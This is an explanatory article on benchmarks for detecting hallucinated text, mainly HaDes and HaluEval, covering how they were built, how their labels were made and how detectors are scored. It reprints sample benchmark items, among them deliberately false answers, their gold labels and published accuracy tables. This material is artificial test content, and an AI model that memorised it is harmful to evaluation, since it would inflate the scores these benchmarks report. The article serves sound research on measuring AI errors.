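# Benchmarks for detecting false and hallucinated text: HaDes, HaluEval and related datasets

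## What is being detected, and how is a detector scored?

Language models sometimes write fluent but false text, which researchers call hallucination. They build datasets to train and test automatic detectors, pairing text with labels that show whether it is false or unsupported. Two of the best known are HaDes (2022), which labels words and phrases in altered Wikipedia passages, and HaluEval (2023), which covers question answering, dialogue and summaries. Older datasets contain falsehoods that people produced, such as political claims, conspiracy theories and pictures with misleading captions. Developers compare detectors by their scores on these datasets, and to interpret those scores, readers need to know what the labels mean and how the scores are calculated.

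### A false answer and its label

One typical item comes from RAGTruth, a dataset of texts that language models wrote from supplied material. The model was given a question about how to explain quartiles and a passage in which the third quartile splits the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%) of data". It wrote that the third quartile splits the highest 75%. A human annotator marked "highest 75%" as an evident conflict with the passage.

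Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, reprint this item and train a small detector on the dataset. The detector receives the passage, question and answer as one sequence. For each token of the answer (a word or piece of a word), it returns a probability that the token is unsupported. Neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 are then merged into a span, a marked stretch of words. According to the label, the detector should mark only "highest 75%" in the quartile answer. But in the same answer, the model also described the median as the middle value of the lower half of the data. This contradicts the passage too, but the printed annotation doesn't mark it, so a detector that correctly flagged those words would lose points.

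The generator is the model that writes the text, and the detector is the model or rule that labels or scores it. The passage is the reference, the source text or correct answer used to check the output. The quartile mistake is a natural error because the generator made it while answering normally.

Many datasets instead contain induced errors, which their builders create by altering true text or instructing a model to write something false. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a competition on finding hallucinated spans, gives an example about the first episode of the television series *The Flash*. The synthetic version changes the correct answer, "October 7, 2014", to "October 7, 2015", and its label covers all fifteen characters although only the last digit differs. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), a language model writes the false answers together with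 a label for each token, and the researchers train detectors on the result.

Induced errors take little effort to label because the label comes with the alteration. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) think this gives less control over label quality than it seems to. A model told to write a false answer may fail to do so, and answers labeled true may contain natural errors that nobody looked for.

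### Faithfulness and factuality

A text is faithful if it agrees with a given source, whether or not that source is true, and factual if it agrees with the facts about the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* with a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election, but one model's summary referred to the "2016 London mayoral election". The year is factual because it is correct, but unfaithful because it is not in the article. The journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary had also added the year.

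The opposite case, an answer that is faithful but false, requires a false source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who supplies a document saying the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where they took place according to that document. The answer "Mars" is faithful to the document but false. A detector that only compares the answer with the document will pass it, and will flag "Paris", which is true but unfaithful.

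How much the difference between "unfaithful" and "false" matters depends on the generator. Maynez and colleagues had annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 articles, written by four models and by the journalists. More than 70% of the models' summaries contained hallucinations, and when a model added information absent from the article, that information was wrong over 90% of the time. "Unfaithful" was therefore a decent stand-in for "false" in those summaries. But the models with the most prior training also had the largest share of true additions, so it presumably becomes a worse stand-in as generators get more prior training.

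Definitions of hallucination differ in the same way. Maynez and colleagues count any span that the source does not support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, mean a plausible falsehood. Bang and colleagues compare the output with the user's input and the model's training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. Papers also disagree on what "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations are. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the source and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere. Kovács and Recski use "intrinsic" for errors that come from the model's own knowledge and "extrinsic" for failures to follow the context. Most of the datasets fit a broad definition of hallucination as model output that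 contradicts its source or the facts, or is supported by neither.

### What the detector sees, and where the label sits

A detector with a reference compares the output to it, while a detector without one has only the output. Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and it answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. The university is right, but the year was 2001 and the title was "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". The wording doesn't reveal the error, so a detector without a reference has to rely on facts from its own training or on indirect signs. One method, SelfCheckGPT, samples several answers from the generator and treats disagreement among them as evidence of error. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation*,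 place HaDes in this reference-free group and point out that real-time applications often have no correct answer available. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to judge whether a text is true or supported, can work with or without a reference.

Labels can also apply to a whole response, a sentence or a span. For their dataset TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues collected a label for each sentence and gave the response the strictest of them, so a long answer with one contradicted sentence counts the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. This is reasonable if any error is unacceptable, but the response label can't show whether the detector found the right sentence.

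Kovács and Recski's larger detector has an F1 score (explained below) of 79.2% on whole responses but only 58.9% on spans. Span F1 counts overlapping characters. If the label is "highest 75%" and the detector marks only "highest", it has found 7 of 11 characters and scores 78%, although "highest" is arguably the only wrong word. Some of the gap between the two scores therefore reflects disagreement about where an error begins and ends.

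### False claims by people

Research on human falsehoods was modelled on journalism. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) gives the example of Donald Trump's statement in a 2020 debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found a gain of about 450,000 before the pandemic and rated the statement false. A claim like this has a known author, who may have a motive for making it.

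Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses "misinformation" for any content that contradicts the best available evidence. This includes disinformation, which is intentionally false, and conspiracy theories, which are motivated rejections of a consensus that attribute secret intent to someone. It also includes model errors, even though no person believed them or meant to deceive with them. Shao's example is from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers.

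The design of a detector probably depends more on the evidence than on the intent behind the text. Each RAGTruth item comes with its reference, but somebody has to find the evidence for a political claim, which can take professional fact-checkers hours or days. Automated systems pick out claims worth checking, retrieve evidence and then issue a verdict. Most rely on a source that their builders trust, such as Wikipedia, without assessing it, so here too a verdict can agree perfectly with bad evidence. Guo and colleagues therefore often prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false". Hallucination detection and fact-checking also overlap, because when a model answers from memory, its checker also has to search for evidence.

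Both fields nevertheless treat the task as classification. The checker picks a label from a short list, which sometimes includes degrees of truth or an option for insufficient information, and doesn't need to know who wrote the text or why. A program can be trained on these labels and scored by counting its right and wrong verdicts. But it may learn a shortcut, predicting the label from a surface feature such as length instead of checking whether the text is true. Some early fact-checking systems were given only the claim, without evidence. Guo and colleagues object that such systems miss well-presented misinformation, including machine-written claims.

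Kalai and colleagues connect classification to generation mathematically. They divide plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and turn a generator into a classifier by counting a text as valid when the generator gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They then score this classifier on a mixture, half valid text and half random errors. If err is the generator's rate of false output and err_c the classifier's error rate, then

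err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the generator's probabilities are. Birthdays make the bound easy to read. Each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date, so |V|/|E| is small, and a well-calibrated generator whose probabilities cannot separate right dates from wrong ones must often state wrong ones. The classifier in this result is the generator itself, so nothing follows about adding a separate detector.

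### Precision, recall and the base rate

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are false. A detector flags 160 of the false answers and mistakenly flags 80 of the 800 true ones.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 answers, 200 of which are false, and flags 240, of which 160 are false. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are false, here 160 of 240, or 67%. Recall is the share of false answers that the detector flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 73%. It is closer to the lower of the two values, so it is high only when both are high. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 160 plus 720 out of 1,000, or 88%. A detector that flags nothing would score 80% accuracy on the same answers without finding any of the false ones.

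F1 depends on which class is the target. The same detector has an F1 of 92% when scored on how well it recognises *true* answers. The HaDes results that Luo and colleagues reproduce include F1 for each class.

F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of items in the dataset that are false. The table shows F1 at different base rates for the same detector, which catches 80% of false answers and wrongly flags 10% of true ones.

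| Base rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy if nothing is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 80% | 84% | 85% | 50% |
| 20% | 67% | 80% | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| 5% | 30% | 80% | 43% | 90% | 95% |

Base rates in real benchmarks differ by this much or nearly as much. Chen and colleagues list rates of 50% for HaluEval's question-answering part, 29.1% for RAGTruth's and 35% for TRIVIA+. They also ran several detectors on RAGTruth questions, and one version of SelfCheckGPT reached a recall of 94% with a precision of 21% and an accuracy of 36%. Those figures imply that about 18% of the test answers were false. Flagging every answer in such a set would give an F1 of roughly 31%, close to the 34% that this version of SelfCheckGPT scored. An LLM judge did much better, with an F1 of 62%, but its accuracy of 81% was no higher than a detector would get by flagging nothing.

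### Scores without a threshold

Many detectors return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of true items wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random false item scores above a random true one. Random scoring gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

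If a detector gives two false answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the false answer scores higher in five of the six false–true pairs. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83.

AUROC does not change when only the base rate changes. That helps when comparing datasets, but it can make a detector look better than it is if its users will rarely see a false answer. With its flags treated as scores of 1 and 0, the detector in the table has an AUROC of 0.85 in every row, but in the last row it raises more than two false alarms for each error it finds.

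### Agreement among annotators

All these scores take the labels as correct, so dataset builders usually report how far their annotators agreed. Raw agreement misleads when one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement between two annotators and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions of chance; Cohen's definition uses each annotator's own label frequencies. If two annotators each call 20% of answers false, chance agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.69. If each calls only 5% false, 90% agreement means they never called the same answer false, and kappa is −0.05.

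Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it can weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Readers interpret it much as they do kappa.

Annotators can make the same mistake, so neither coefficient shows that the labels are right. Chen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for TRIVIA+, whose source documents can be very long. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. In the first round of labelling, the researchers collected up to six judgements per sentence.

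## How was HaDes built, and what does it measure?

HaDes was the first dataset for detecting hallucinated spans without a reference. Earlier work either compared the output with a source text or judged whole sentences and documents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues introduced HaDes in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation* (2022). They had chatbots and autocomplete tools in mind, where a detector would ideally catch a wrong word while the model is still generating text. They found no existing detector that fitted the task, so they also built the first ones.

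Each item is a passage with one marked span, which the detector labels "hallucination" or "not hallucination". In one passage, a woman gives birth to her first child in 1933, and her friends attend her funeral in July 1926. The correct label is "hallucination" if the marked word is "funeral", and "not hallucination" if it is "grandparents", in the sentence about whom she lived with. Because the span is already marked, the task is easier than searching a whole answer for errors, as Kovács and Recski's detector does.

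### Altering Wikipedia

The passages come from the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles, without those shorter than five sentences. Liu and colleagues kept the first two sentences of each passage as they were, so that every marked span would have some context before it. They altered the rest in three steps:

1. They blanked out randomly chosen words, skipping punctuation and common function words. They treated a name such as "San Diego" as one unit.
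2. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, filled the blanks from left to right. It sampled each token from its ten most probable candidates and could not reuse the original token.
3. They made 20 altered versions of each passage and kept the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2, a small model that predicts text from left to right. Perplexity is low when a model gives a text high probability, so this step favoured fluent versions.

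The result was about a million altered passages. One describes Operation Valkyrie, a German emergency plan from the Second World War that conspirators rewrote for use against the Nazi leadership. The alteration changed their plan to "disarm" the SS into a plan "to directly attack" it. One word became three presumably because BERT splits "disarm" into three tokens, and the method keeps the number of tokens fixed. Annotators saw both versions and judged whether the two phrases were consistent in context. They found them inconsistent, since a force can be disarmed without an attack, so the span was labelled a hallucination. In the same passage, labourers "working in" German factories became labourers "employed by" them, which the annotators accepted.

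The Valkyrie passage contains about a dozen such changes. For example, "government" became "army", and "german cities" became "german forces". The detector classifies one span at a time, but the other changes remain in the text, so some of the context it relies on may also be false.

### Choosing which spans to label

Labelling a million passages would have cost too much, and a random sample would have been unbalanced, since annotators in the first rounds labelled about 90% of the altered spans as hallucinated. Liu and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of hallucinated and non-hallucinated spans, and fewer obvious cases.

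The HaDes researchers labeled spans in 14 rounds, which grew from about 200 spans to about 4,000 per round. They chose the first batch at random. Before each later round, they trained a BERT-based detector on all the labels so far and used it to choose the next batch. They discarded spans on which this detector was very confident either way, replacements that nearly paraphrased the original, and most swaps of one name or date for another.

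They then thinned out the spans that the detector flagged as hallucinated, keeping only a fraction s of them. Their formula uses the detector's error rates, but in terms of counts it reduces to

s = (TN − FN) / (TP − FP)

where TP is the number of hallucinated spans that the detector flags, FN the number it misses, FP the number of sound spans it wrongly flags, and TN the number it rightly leaves alone. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidate spans are hallucinated, and the detector flags 855 of those and 30 of the 100 sound ones. Then s = (70 − 45) / (855 − 30), or about 3%. Keeping 3% of the flagged spans and all of the unflagged ones leaves about 71 of each kind. The method only works if the detector misses fewer hallucinated spans than the number of sound ones it clears.

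In the example, the detector missed 45 of the 71 hallucinated spans that remain after this selection, so HaDes is probably harder for BERT-like detectors than a random sample of altered spans would be. Its base rate is also a design choice, so it doesn't measure how often BERT or any other generator writes something false.

Four annotators judged each span, and up to two more were added if the first four could not reach a consensus. Annotators had to pass a short qualification test, and the researchers checked the work of anyone who answered too quickly or always chose the same label. The annotators gave 71,226 judgements on 12,719 spans. Liu and colleagues kept the 10,954 spans (86%) that reached a consensus and split them into 8,754 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 for testing. Of the spans they kept, 54.5% are hallucinated.

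Krippendorff's alpha is high, at 0.87, but it presumably describes only the spans that were kept. If annotators were evenly split on the 14% that Liu and colleagues discarded, alpha for the full set would be at most about 0.83, even with perfect agreement on the rest. The benchmark therefore leaves out the cases that people found hardest to judge even when they could see the original text.

### What the label means

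The annotators compared each altered span with the original Wikipedia passage, so strictly speaking the label records faithfulness to that passage. The detector isn't given the original and has to predict the label from the surrounding text and what it learned in training. *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (Kumar, 2025) describes HaDes as dependent on reference comparisons, which is true of the labelling but not of the detector's input.

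The missing original matters more for some spans than for others. Liu and colleagues give examples of several kinds of error, and a careful reader can detect some of them from the text alone. A Colombian cyclist who raced from 1985 to 1987 cannot have been "born" in April 1992 (he died then). Other errors require specialist knowledge. One passage gives an officer the acting rank of "brigadier general", where the original had "major general". Both ranks exist and fit the sentence, so a detector without information about this officer can only guess whether the span is wrong.

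In at least one example, the altered sentence may not be false. The original described a meeting about drug and alcohol problems among teenagers, and the altered version describes a meeting about such problems "for many in their community". Liu and colleagues list this as incoherence or improper wording. But the new sentence reads normally and is vaguer than the original without contradicting it, so nobody could identify it as a hallucination without seeing what it replaced.

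Before settling on altered text, Liu and colleagues ran a pilot study in which annotators labeled individual words in text written by GPT-3, a much larger generator. The annotators had no original to compare the text with and had trouble agreeing. So few labels would have been usable that the researchers dropped the plan. With altered text, annotators could check the changes against the original.

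This is a serious limitation, because the annotators in the pilot were attempting roughly what a HaDes detector has to do. People agreed (alpha of 0.87) when they could compare two versions, but that is an easier task. Liu and colleagues report no human score for the detector's version of the task, so it is unclear how close to 100% any detector could come. Some of a detector's errors on HaDes will be on spans that nobody could have judged from the passage.

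### Offline and online detection

HaDes has two settings. In the offline setting, the detector reads the marked span and the text on both sides of it, as it could when checking a finished document. In the online setting, it reads only the span and the text before it, as it would have to when checking a generator's words as they appear, perhaps to block them.

Liu and colleagues tested four pretrained language models of about 350 million parameters each. They left the models almost entirely unchanged and trained a small classifier on their internal activations for the marked span. For comparison, they also trained two simple classifiers on surface features, such as the span's part of speech, whether it is a name, and how probable BERT considers it. These are the accuracies on the test set:

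| Detector | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on surface features | 62.3% | – |
| Support vector machine on surface features | 63.7% | – |
| BERT | 71.9% | 71.0% |
| XLNet | 72.3% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa | 72.8% | 70.7% |
| GPT-2 | – | 71.6% |

The surface features need text on both sides, and GPT-2 reads only from left to right, hence the gaps.

About 47% of the test spans are hallucinated, judging by the recall figures that Liu and colleagues publish for each label, so a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of about 53%. The best offline detector scores 20 points higher than that, and the better of the two simple classifiers scores 11 points higher, although it cannot work out what the passage claims.

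Text after the span seems to help a little. All three models that Liu and colleagues tried in both settings were one to two points more accurate offline. But with 1,200 test spans, the sampling error on each accuracy is about 1.3 points, and BERT's AUROC is 0.79 in both settings. The amount of text matters more. BERT's performance rose quickly as its window widened to about 80 tokens, then levelled off. The offline advantage was largest at around 75 tokens and disappeared beyond 150, possibly because the preceding text then held enough information.

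The offline setting also lets a detector use mismatches between an altered word and the text after it, much of which a Wikipedia editor wrote to follow the original word. In one passage, the civil rights attorney Joseph Margulies became a "documentary writer", but the sentence still mentions his book about Guantanamo and presidential power. A generator that had written "documentary writer" might well have continued with the title of a film. A detector can learn to notice such mismatches in HaDes and then find few of them in text that a model wrote from start to finish.

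### Parts of speech and the German version

The simple classifiers do as well as they do partly because a detector can gain several points by using a word's type as a shortcut to its label. About two-thirds of the verbs in HaDes are labelled "not hallucination", probably because many verbs have near-synonyms. Most adjectives and adverbs are labelled "hallucination", as are over 90% of named entities, which make up about a tenth of the spans.

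Word probability is a less useful clue. On average, BERT unexpectedly gave hallucinated spans a higher probability than sound ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that machine-written text tends to be overconfident. But the standard deviation within each group is more than four times the average, so a few extreme values may account for much of the difference.

A German version of the dataset gives better evidence of the shortcut. In *anHalten*, Herrlein, Hung and Glavaš (2024) machine-translated the 1,000 validation passages and 876 training passages, and a native speaker corrected the translations. They used the validation set because the test labels were not public. They kept the original labels, so the German labels also record whether a word departed from an English Wikipedia article.

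They then looked at verbs, nouns and adjectives separately in the online setting, removing items until each group had equal numbers of hallucinated and sound spans, so that part of speech no longer helped predict the label. Accuracy was 66% on adjectives (of which there were only 62), 58% on nouns and 52% on verbs, which is close to chance. The detector found only 16% of the hallucinated verbs and correctly labeled 89% of the sound ones. It treated nearly every verb as sound, matching the pattern in the training labels. Herrlein and colleagues call for more work on this imbalance. Their test covers one multilingual model in German, but the English detectors learned from the same uneven labels and may well have the same bias.

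The German data also shows how well detection carries over to another language. When trained only on the English data, the multilingual model XLM-R reached 63% accuracy offline and 64% online. Adding 100 German examples raised both figures to about 65%, and adding all 876 raised them to 68% and 67%. Machine translation of the whole training set supplied 6,344 usable passages but did only about as well as those 876 corrected examples. Over a quarter of the translated passages were discarded because the marked span no longer matched the text. With a 200-token window, the offline setting had no consistent advantage, much as Liu and colleagues had found with long windows in English.

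### Altered words and a generator's own errors

HaDes is meant to help detect errors by text generators, but its errors come from BERT filling in blanks in text that people had written. In *UHGEval*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2023) object that randomly altering correct text produces a different distribution of errors than a model produces when writing freely. They argue that it is hard to know whether a generator would make these mistakes on its own. Such text is also of little use for studying why a model hallucinates, because the model under study did not write it. Their dataset instead collects errors that Chinese models made when freely continuing news articles.

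The way HaDes was made supports the objection. BERT had to replace a word even when the original was the best choice, and it had access to the text that followed. A generator writing from left to right is free to use the best word and has no access to later text. It may also invent a whole event or carry one mistake through several sentences, whereas nearly every alteration in HaDes is a single word or name in an otherwise human text.

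Liu and colleagues also tested their BERT detector on a passage by GPT-3 about a census of agriculture. It gave high hallucination scores to "greenhouse gas emission" and "complete enumeration", neither of which appears in the census questionnaire they checked. It also gave a high score to "structures and buildings", which differs only slightly from an item on the questionnaire. This is encouraging, but one passage without full labels is not enough to measure how often the detector is right about GPT-3's text.

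Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, keep HaDes's fine-grained, reference-free task but build their dataset differently. They also argue that synthesised hallucinations cover too few kinds of error, so they collected natural errors by having GPT-4o-mini answer mathematics problems normally. Four other language models, instead of crowd workers, marked the faulty passages in each answer. The researchers combined these marks into a score for every token, giving more weight to models that had agreed more with stronger models on a small validation set. They then trained detectors of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict the scores.

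These detectors receive the problem and the whole answer and have to find the errors themselves. On one set of 500 problems, training raised the largest detector's token-level F1 on faulty answers from 49% to 65%, and the smallest detector's from 10% to 64%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, scored 55%. After training, the largest detector left 99% of the tokens in correct answers unflagged.

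The change of subject also makes undecidable spans less of a problem. A faulty step in a calculation can usually be detected from the problem and the earlier steps, whereas an officer's rank in a biography often can't be checked without an outside source. But the labels now depend on models' judgement. For the test answers, Min and colleagues averaged the marks given by GPT-5 and o3, two of OpenAI's stronger models. Human raters scored the quality of the mathematics annotations at 4.63 out of 5, which is reassuring, but a general rating is weaker evidence than independent human labels.

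A detector trained on natural errors also may not work on text from other generators. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same 500 problems, the largest detector's F1 fell from 65% to 41%. Retraining it on a mixture that included Gemini's mathematics answers raised F1 only to 42%. Retraining helped more with the switch from mathematics to programming. On one set of programming problems answered by GPT-4o-mini, adding code to the training data raised the detector's F1 from 49% to 74%.

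## How was HaluEval built, and what do its scores mean?

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contains 35,000 examples for testing whether language models can recognise hallucinations. For 30,000 of them, ChatGPT wrote a whole false text on request, whereas in HaDes, BERT changed single words in human text. These 30,000 examples therefore contain induced errors. The other 5,000 are responses that ChatGPT gave to general instructions and that people then checked for natural errors.

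### False answers written to order

Li and colleagues drew 10,000 items from each of three existing datasets. HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, OpenDialKG has conversations based on known facts, and CNN/Daily Mail has news articles with summaries. Every item came with a correct answer, reply or summary. The researchers gave ChatGPT the correct version and the supporting text, and prompted it to write a plausible but false alternative.

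The instruction for questions includes a worked example about Zilpo Road in Kentucky. The question is which U.S. highway leads to the road and is also known as Midland Trail. According to the supplied text, U.S. Highway 60 leads there and is the historic Midland Trail, so the right answer is "U.S. Highway 60". The sample false answer, "U.S. Highway 70", contradicts the text, but it names a U.S. highway, as the question requires, and its wording doesn't show that it is false.

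The instruction describes four patterns of error:

1. The answer contradicts the supplied text, as "U.S. Highway 70" does.
2. The answer misunderstands the question.
3. The answer is too general or too specific.
4. Nobody could infer the answer from the supplied text.

ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, one after receiving the whole instruction at once and the other after receiving it piece by piece in a conversation. Li and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to select "the best and correct answer" from the two. The examples in that request paired a right answer with a false one, even though both answers ChatGPT had to choose between were false. They kept the answer it chose, expecting it to be more plausible and so harder to detect.

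They made the false replies and summaries in the same way, but with different patterns of error. In 8,330 of the 10,000 false replies, the error is a name swapped for a similar one. The example in the instruction names Steven Spielberg instead of Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight*.

### Are the false answers always false?

Li and colleagues describe no human check of the 30,000 false texts, and they acknowledge that the quality depends on how well ChatGPT followed complicated instructions. One of the four patterns, answers that are too general or too specific, allows true answers. For example, "A highway in Kentucky" would be too general an answer to the Zilpo Road question, but it would be true. The researchers count 5,102 answers of this type among the 10,000 meant to be false. The instructions also required a factually incorrect answer, so some of these will be false,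 but the count doesn't show how many.

The correct texts can also contain hallucinations. In the worked example for summaries, the article describes a neglected chameleon that a dog walker found in Marl Park. The false summary places the animal in "a Cardiff park" and the correct summary places it in "Cardiff Bay", but the printed article doesn't mention Cardiff. A summary counts as a hallucination if some of its information does not follow from the document, so the correct summary is one too. Maynez and colleagues found the same problem in the BBC's summary of the Goldsmith article.

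*HalluSAE* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often HaluEval's labels are debatable. The paper used GPT-4o and human experts to annotate 1,876 HaluEval samples and discarded 76 (4%) as ambiguous. A quarter of the discarded samples had the wrong level of detail, such as "China" instead of "Beijing". HaluEval's instructions deliberately call for this kind of answer.

False answers written by a model are also hard to check automatically. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes a Turkish dataset in which a faulty setting cut many of the false answers to a few words. One LLM judge picked the right answer only 64% of the time on this dataset, against 96% on HaluEval's English questions. The gap persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 to 500 items, and it looked like the judge was weak in Turkish. The gap disappeared once the false answers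 were complete, and Ballı found the fault only by reading them. When a program makes errors by replacing a number or a word, as in HaDes, comparing the result with the original will catch a failed replacement, but HaluEval has no equivalent check. Ballı didn't audit HaluEval, so this is a reason to read a sample of its items, not evidence that they are faulty.

### ChatGPT's natural errors

For the human-labelled part, Li and colleagues began with the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a dataset for training chatbots. They had ChatGPT respond to each instruction three times and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. They kept the 5,000 instructions whose responses were least similar, treating disagreement as a sign of error, as SelfCheckGPT does.

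Three people labelled each response, and the majority label was used. The thirty annotators had at least an undergraduate education, used search engines, and had agreed well with the researchers on a test set. They marked a response as hallucinated if it contained anything false, unverifiable or irrelevant, and listed the hallucinated spans. When asked for the oldest photo of a cat, ChatGPT named a daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon", which it attributed to Antoine Claudet and dated to 1840. The annotators marked this claim as a hallucination.

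Fleiss's kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two annotators, was 0.811. Since about a fifth of the responses were labelled as hallucinated, this means that any two annotators agreed on roughly 94% of all responses. That is good agreement for a task without a supplied reference, and much better than in the HaDes pilot study. Judging a whole response is probably easier than labelling single words, since annotators don't have to agree on where the error is.

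The annotators found hallucinations in 977 of the 5,000 responses, or 19.5%. In the published abstract, Li and colleagues describe this as "about 19.5% user queries", which is easy to misread as a rate for ordinary use, because the researchers had kept only the tenth of the instructions on which ChatGPT was least consistent. If the other 47,000 had produced no hallucinations, the rate for the whole set would have been 1.9%. The true rate for the whole set is presumably between 1.9% and 19.5%, and closer to 19.5% if inconsistency is a poor sign of error. It may well be a poor sign for some requests, because three different stories written to the same instruction can all be fine.

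### The results in 2023

Li and colleagues then used the dataset to test eleven models as LLM judges. For each of the 30,000 generated items, they chose the right or the false text at random, so about half of the texts were false. The model had to say "yes" if the text contained a hallucination and "no" if it didn't. It saw the article when judging a summary, but it had to judge answers and dialogue replies without the supporting facts. These are the accuracies, with two rows added for a detector that gives the same verdict every time:

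| Model | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.6% | 72.4% | 58.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude 2 | 69.8% | 64.7% | 57.8% | 75.0% |
| Claude | 67.6% | 64.8% | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| text-davinci-002 | 60.1% | 60.8% | 47.8% | 80.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.7% | 68.4% | 48.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-3 | 49.2% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 72.7% |
| Llama 2 | 49.6% | 44.0% | 49.6% | 20.5% |
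| ChatGLM | 47.9% | 44.4% | 48.6% | 30.9% |
| Falcon | 39.7% | 29.1% | 42.7% | 19.0% |
| Vicuna | 60.3% | 46.4% | 45.6% | 19.5% |
| Alpaca (the model) | 6.7% | 17.6% | 20.6% | 9.5% |
| *Always "no"* | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 80.5% |
| *Always "yes"* | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | 19.5% |

ChatGPT did only somewhat better than chance on questions and summaries. Li and colleagues conclude that the false texts are hard to recognise because they closely resemble the true ones. They also used ChatGPT to select the most convincing false texts, so the test may be harder for ChatGPT than for other models. Claude 2 did beat ChatGPT on questions, but not on dialogue or summaries.

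Alpaca scored 6.7% on questions, probably because it often failed to answer "yes" or "no" and the scoring counted those replies as errors. If it had given the wrong verdict 93% of the time, reversing its verdicts would produce a detector with 93% accuracy, so the score can't be a measure of how well it recognises hallucinations.

Li and colleagues also report that ChatGPT failed to recognise 3,109 false answers, 891 false dialogue replies and 3,868 false summaries. It missed roughly three-quarters of the false summaries it was given. Its accuracy on summaries implies about 4,150 errors, so nearly all of those errors were false summaries it missed. In dialogue, about two-thirds of its errors were false alarms. The reported counts need some caution, because the breakdown by pattern wrongly attributes 3,106 of the missed summaries to a pattern with only 2,614 examples in the dataset.

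### The same answer every time

Annotators found no hallucination in 4,023 of the 5,000 responses to general instructions, so a detector that always answered "no" would score 80.5%. None of the eleven models scores that high. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 fall short by no more than three responses, so they probably answered "no" almost every time. Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon all score within a percentage point of 19.5%, the score for always answering "yes". Li and colleagues do not report these constant-answer scores, which are calculated here from the published counts.

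The difference between ChatGPT's score and Llama 2's, which appears to be about fourfold, may mostly reflect which verdict each model gave more often. On question answering, where giving either verdict every time scores about 50%, Llama 2 scored 49.6% and ChatGPT scored only 13 points higher.

ChatGPT could have detected some hallucinations and still scored just below 80.5%. If it answered "yes" or "no" every time, its 79.4% accuracy means that it raised 51 more false alarms than it caught hallucinations. It could have caught none and raised 51 false alarms, or caught 300 and raised 351. In the second case, its precision would be 46%, more than double the base rate, which might make it useful for shortlisting doubtful responses. Readers would need precision and recall to know which case is closer to the truth.

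A later table in the same paper gives ChatGPT's accuracy on the general instructions as 86.2%, although its other three scores match the earlier ones. The paper does not explain the difference. An accuracy of 86.2% would be almost six points better than always answering "no", so whether ChatGPT beat that baseline depends on which table is right.

### Supplied facts, reasoning and a second answer

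Li and colleagues tried three ways of improving ChatGPT's judgments. They gave it relevant facts from Wikipedia, asked it to reason step by step, or showed it the correct and false texts together and asked which was which.

| Prompt | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.6% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| With supplied facts | 76.8% | 73.8% | – |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 59.6% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
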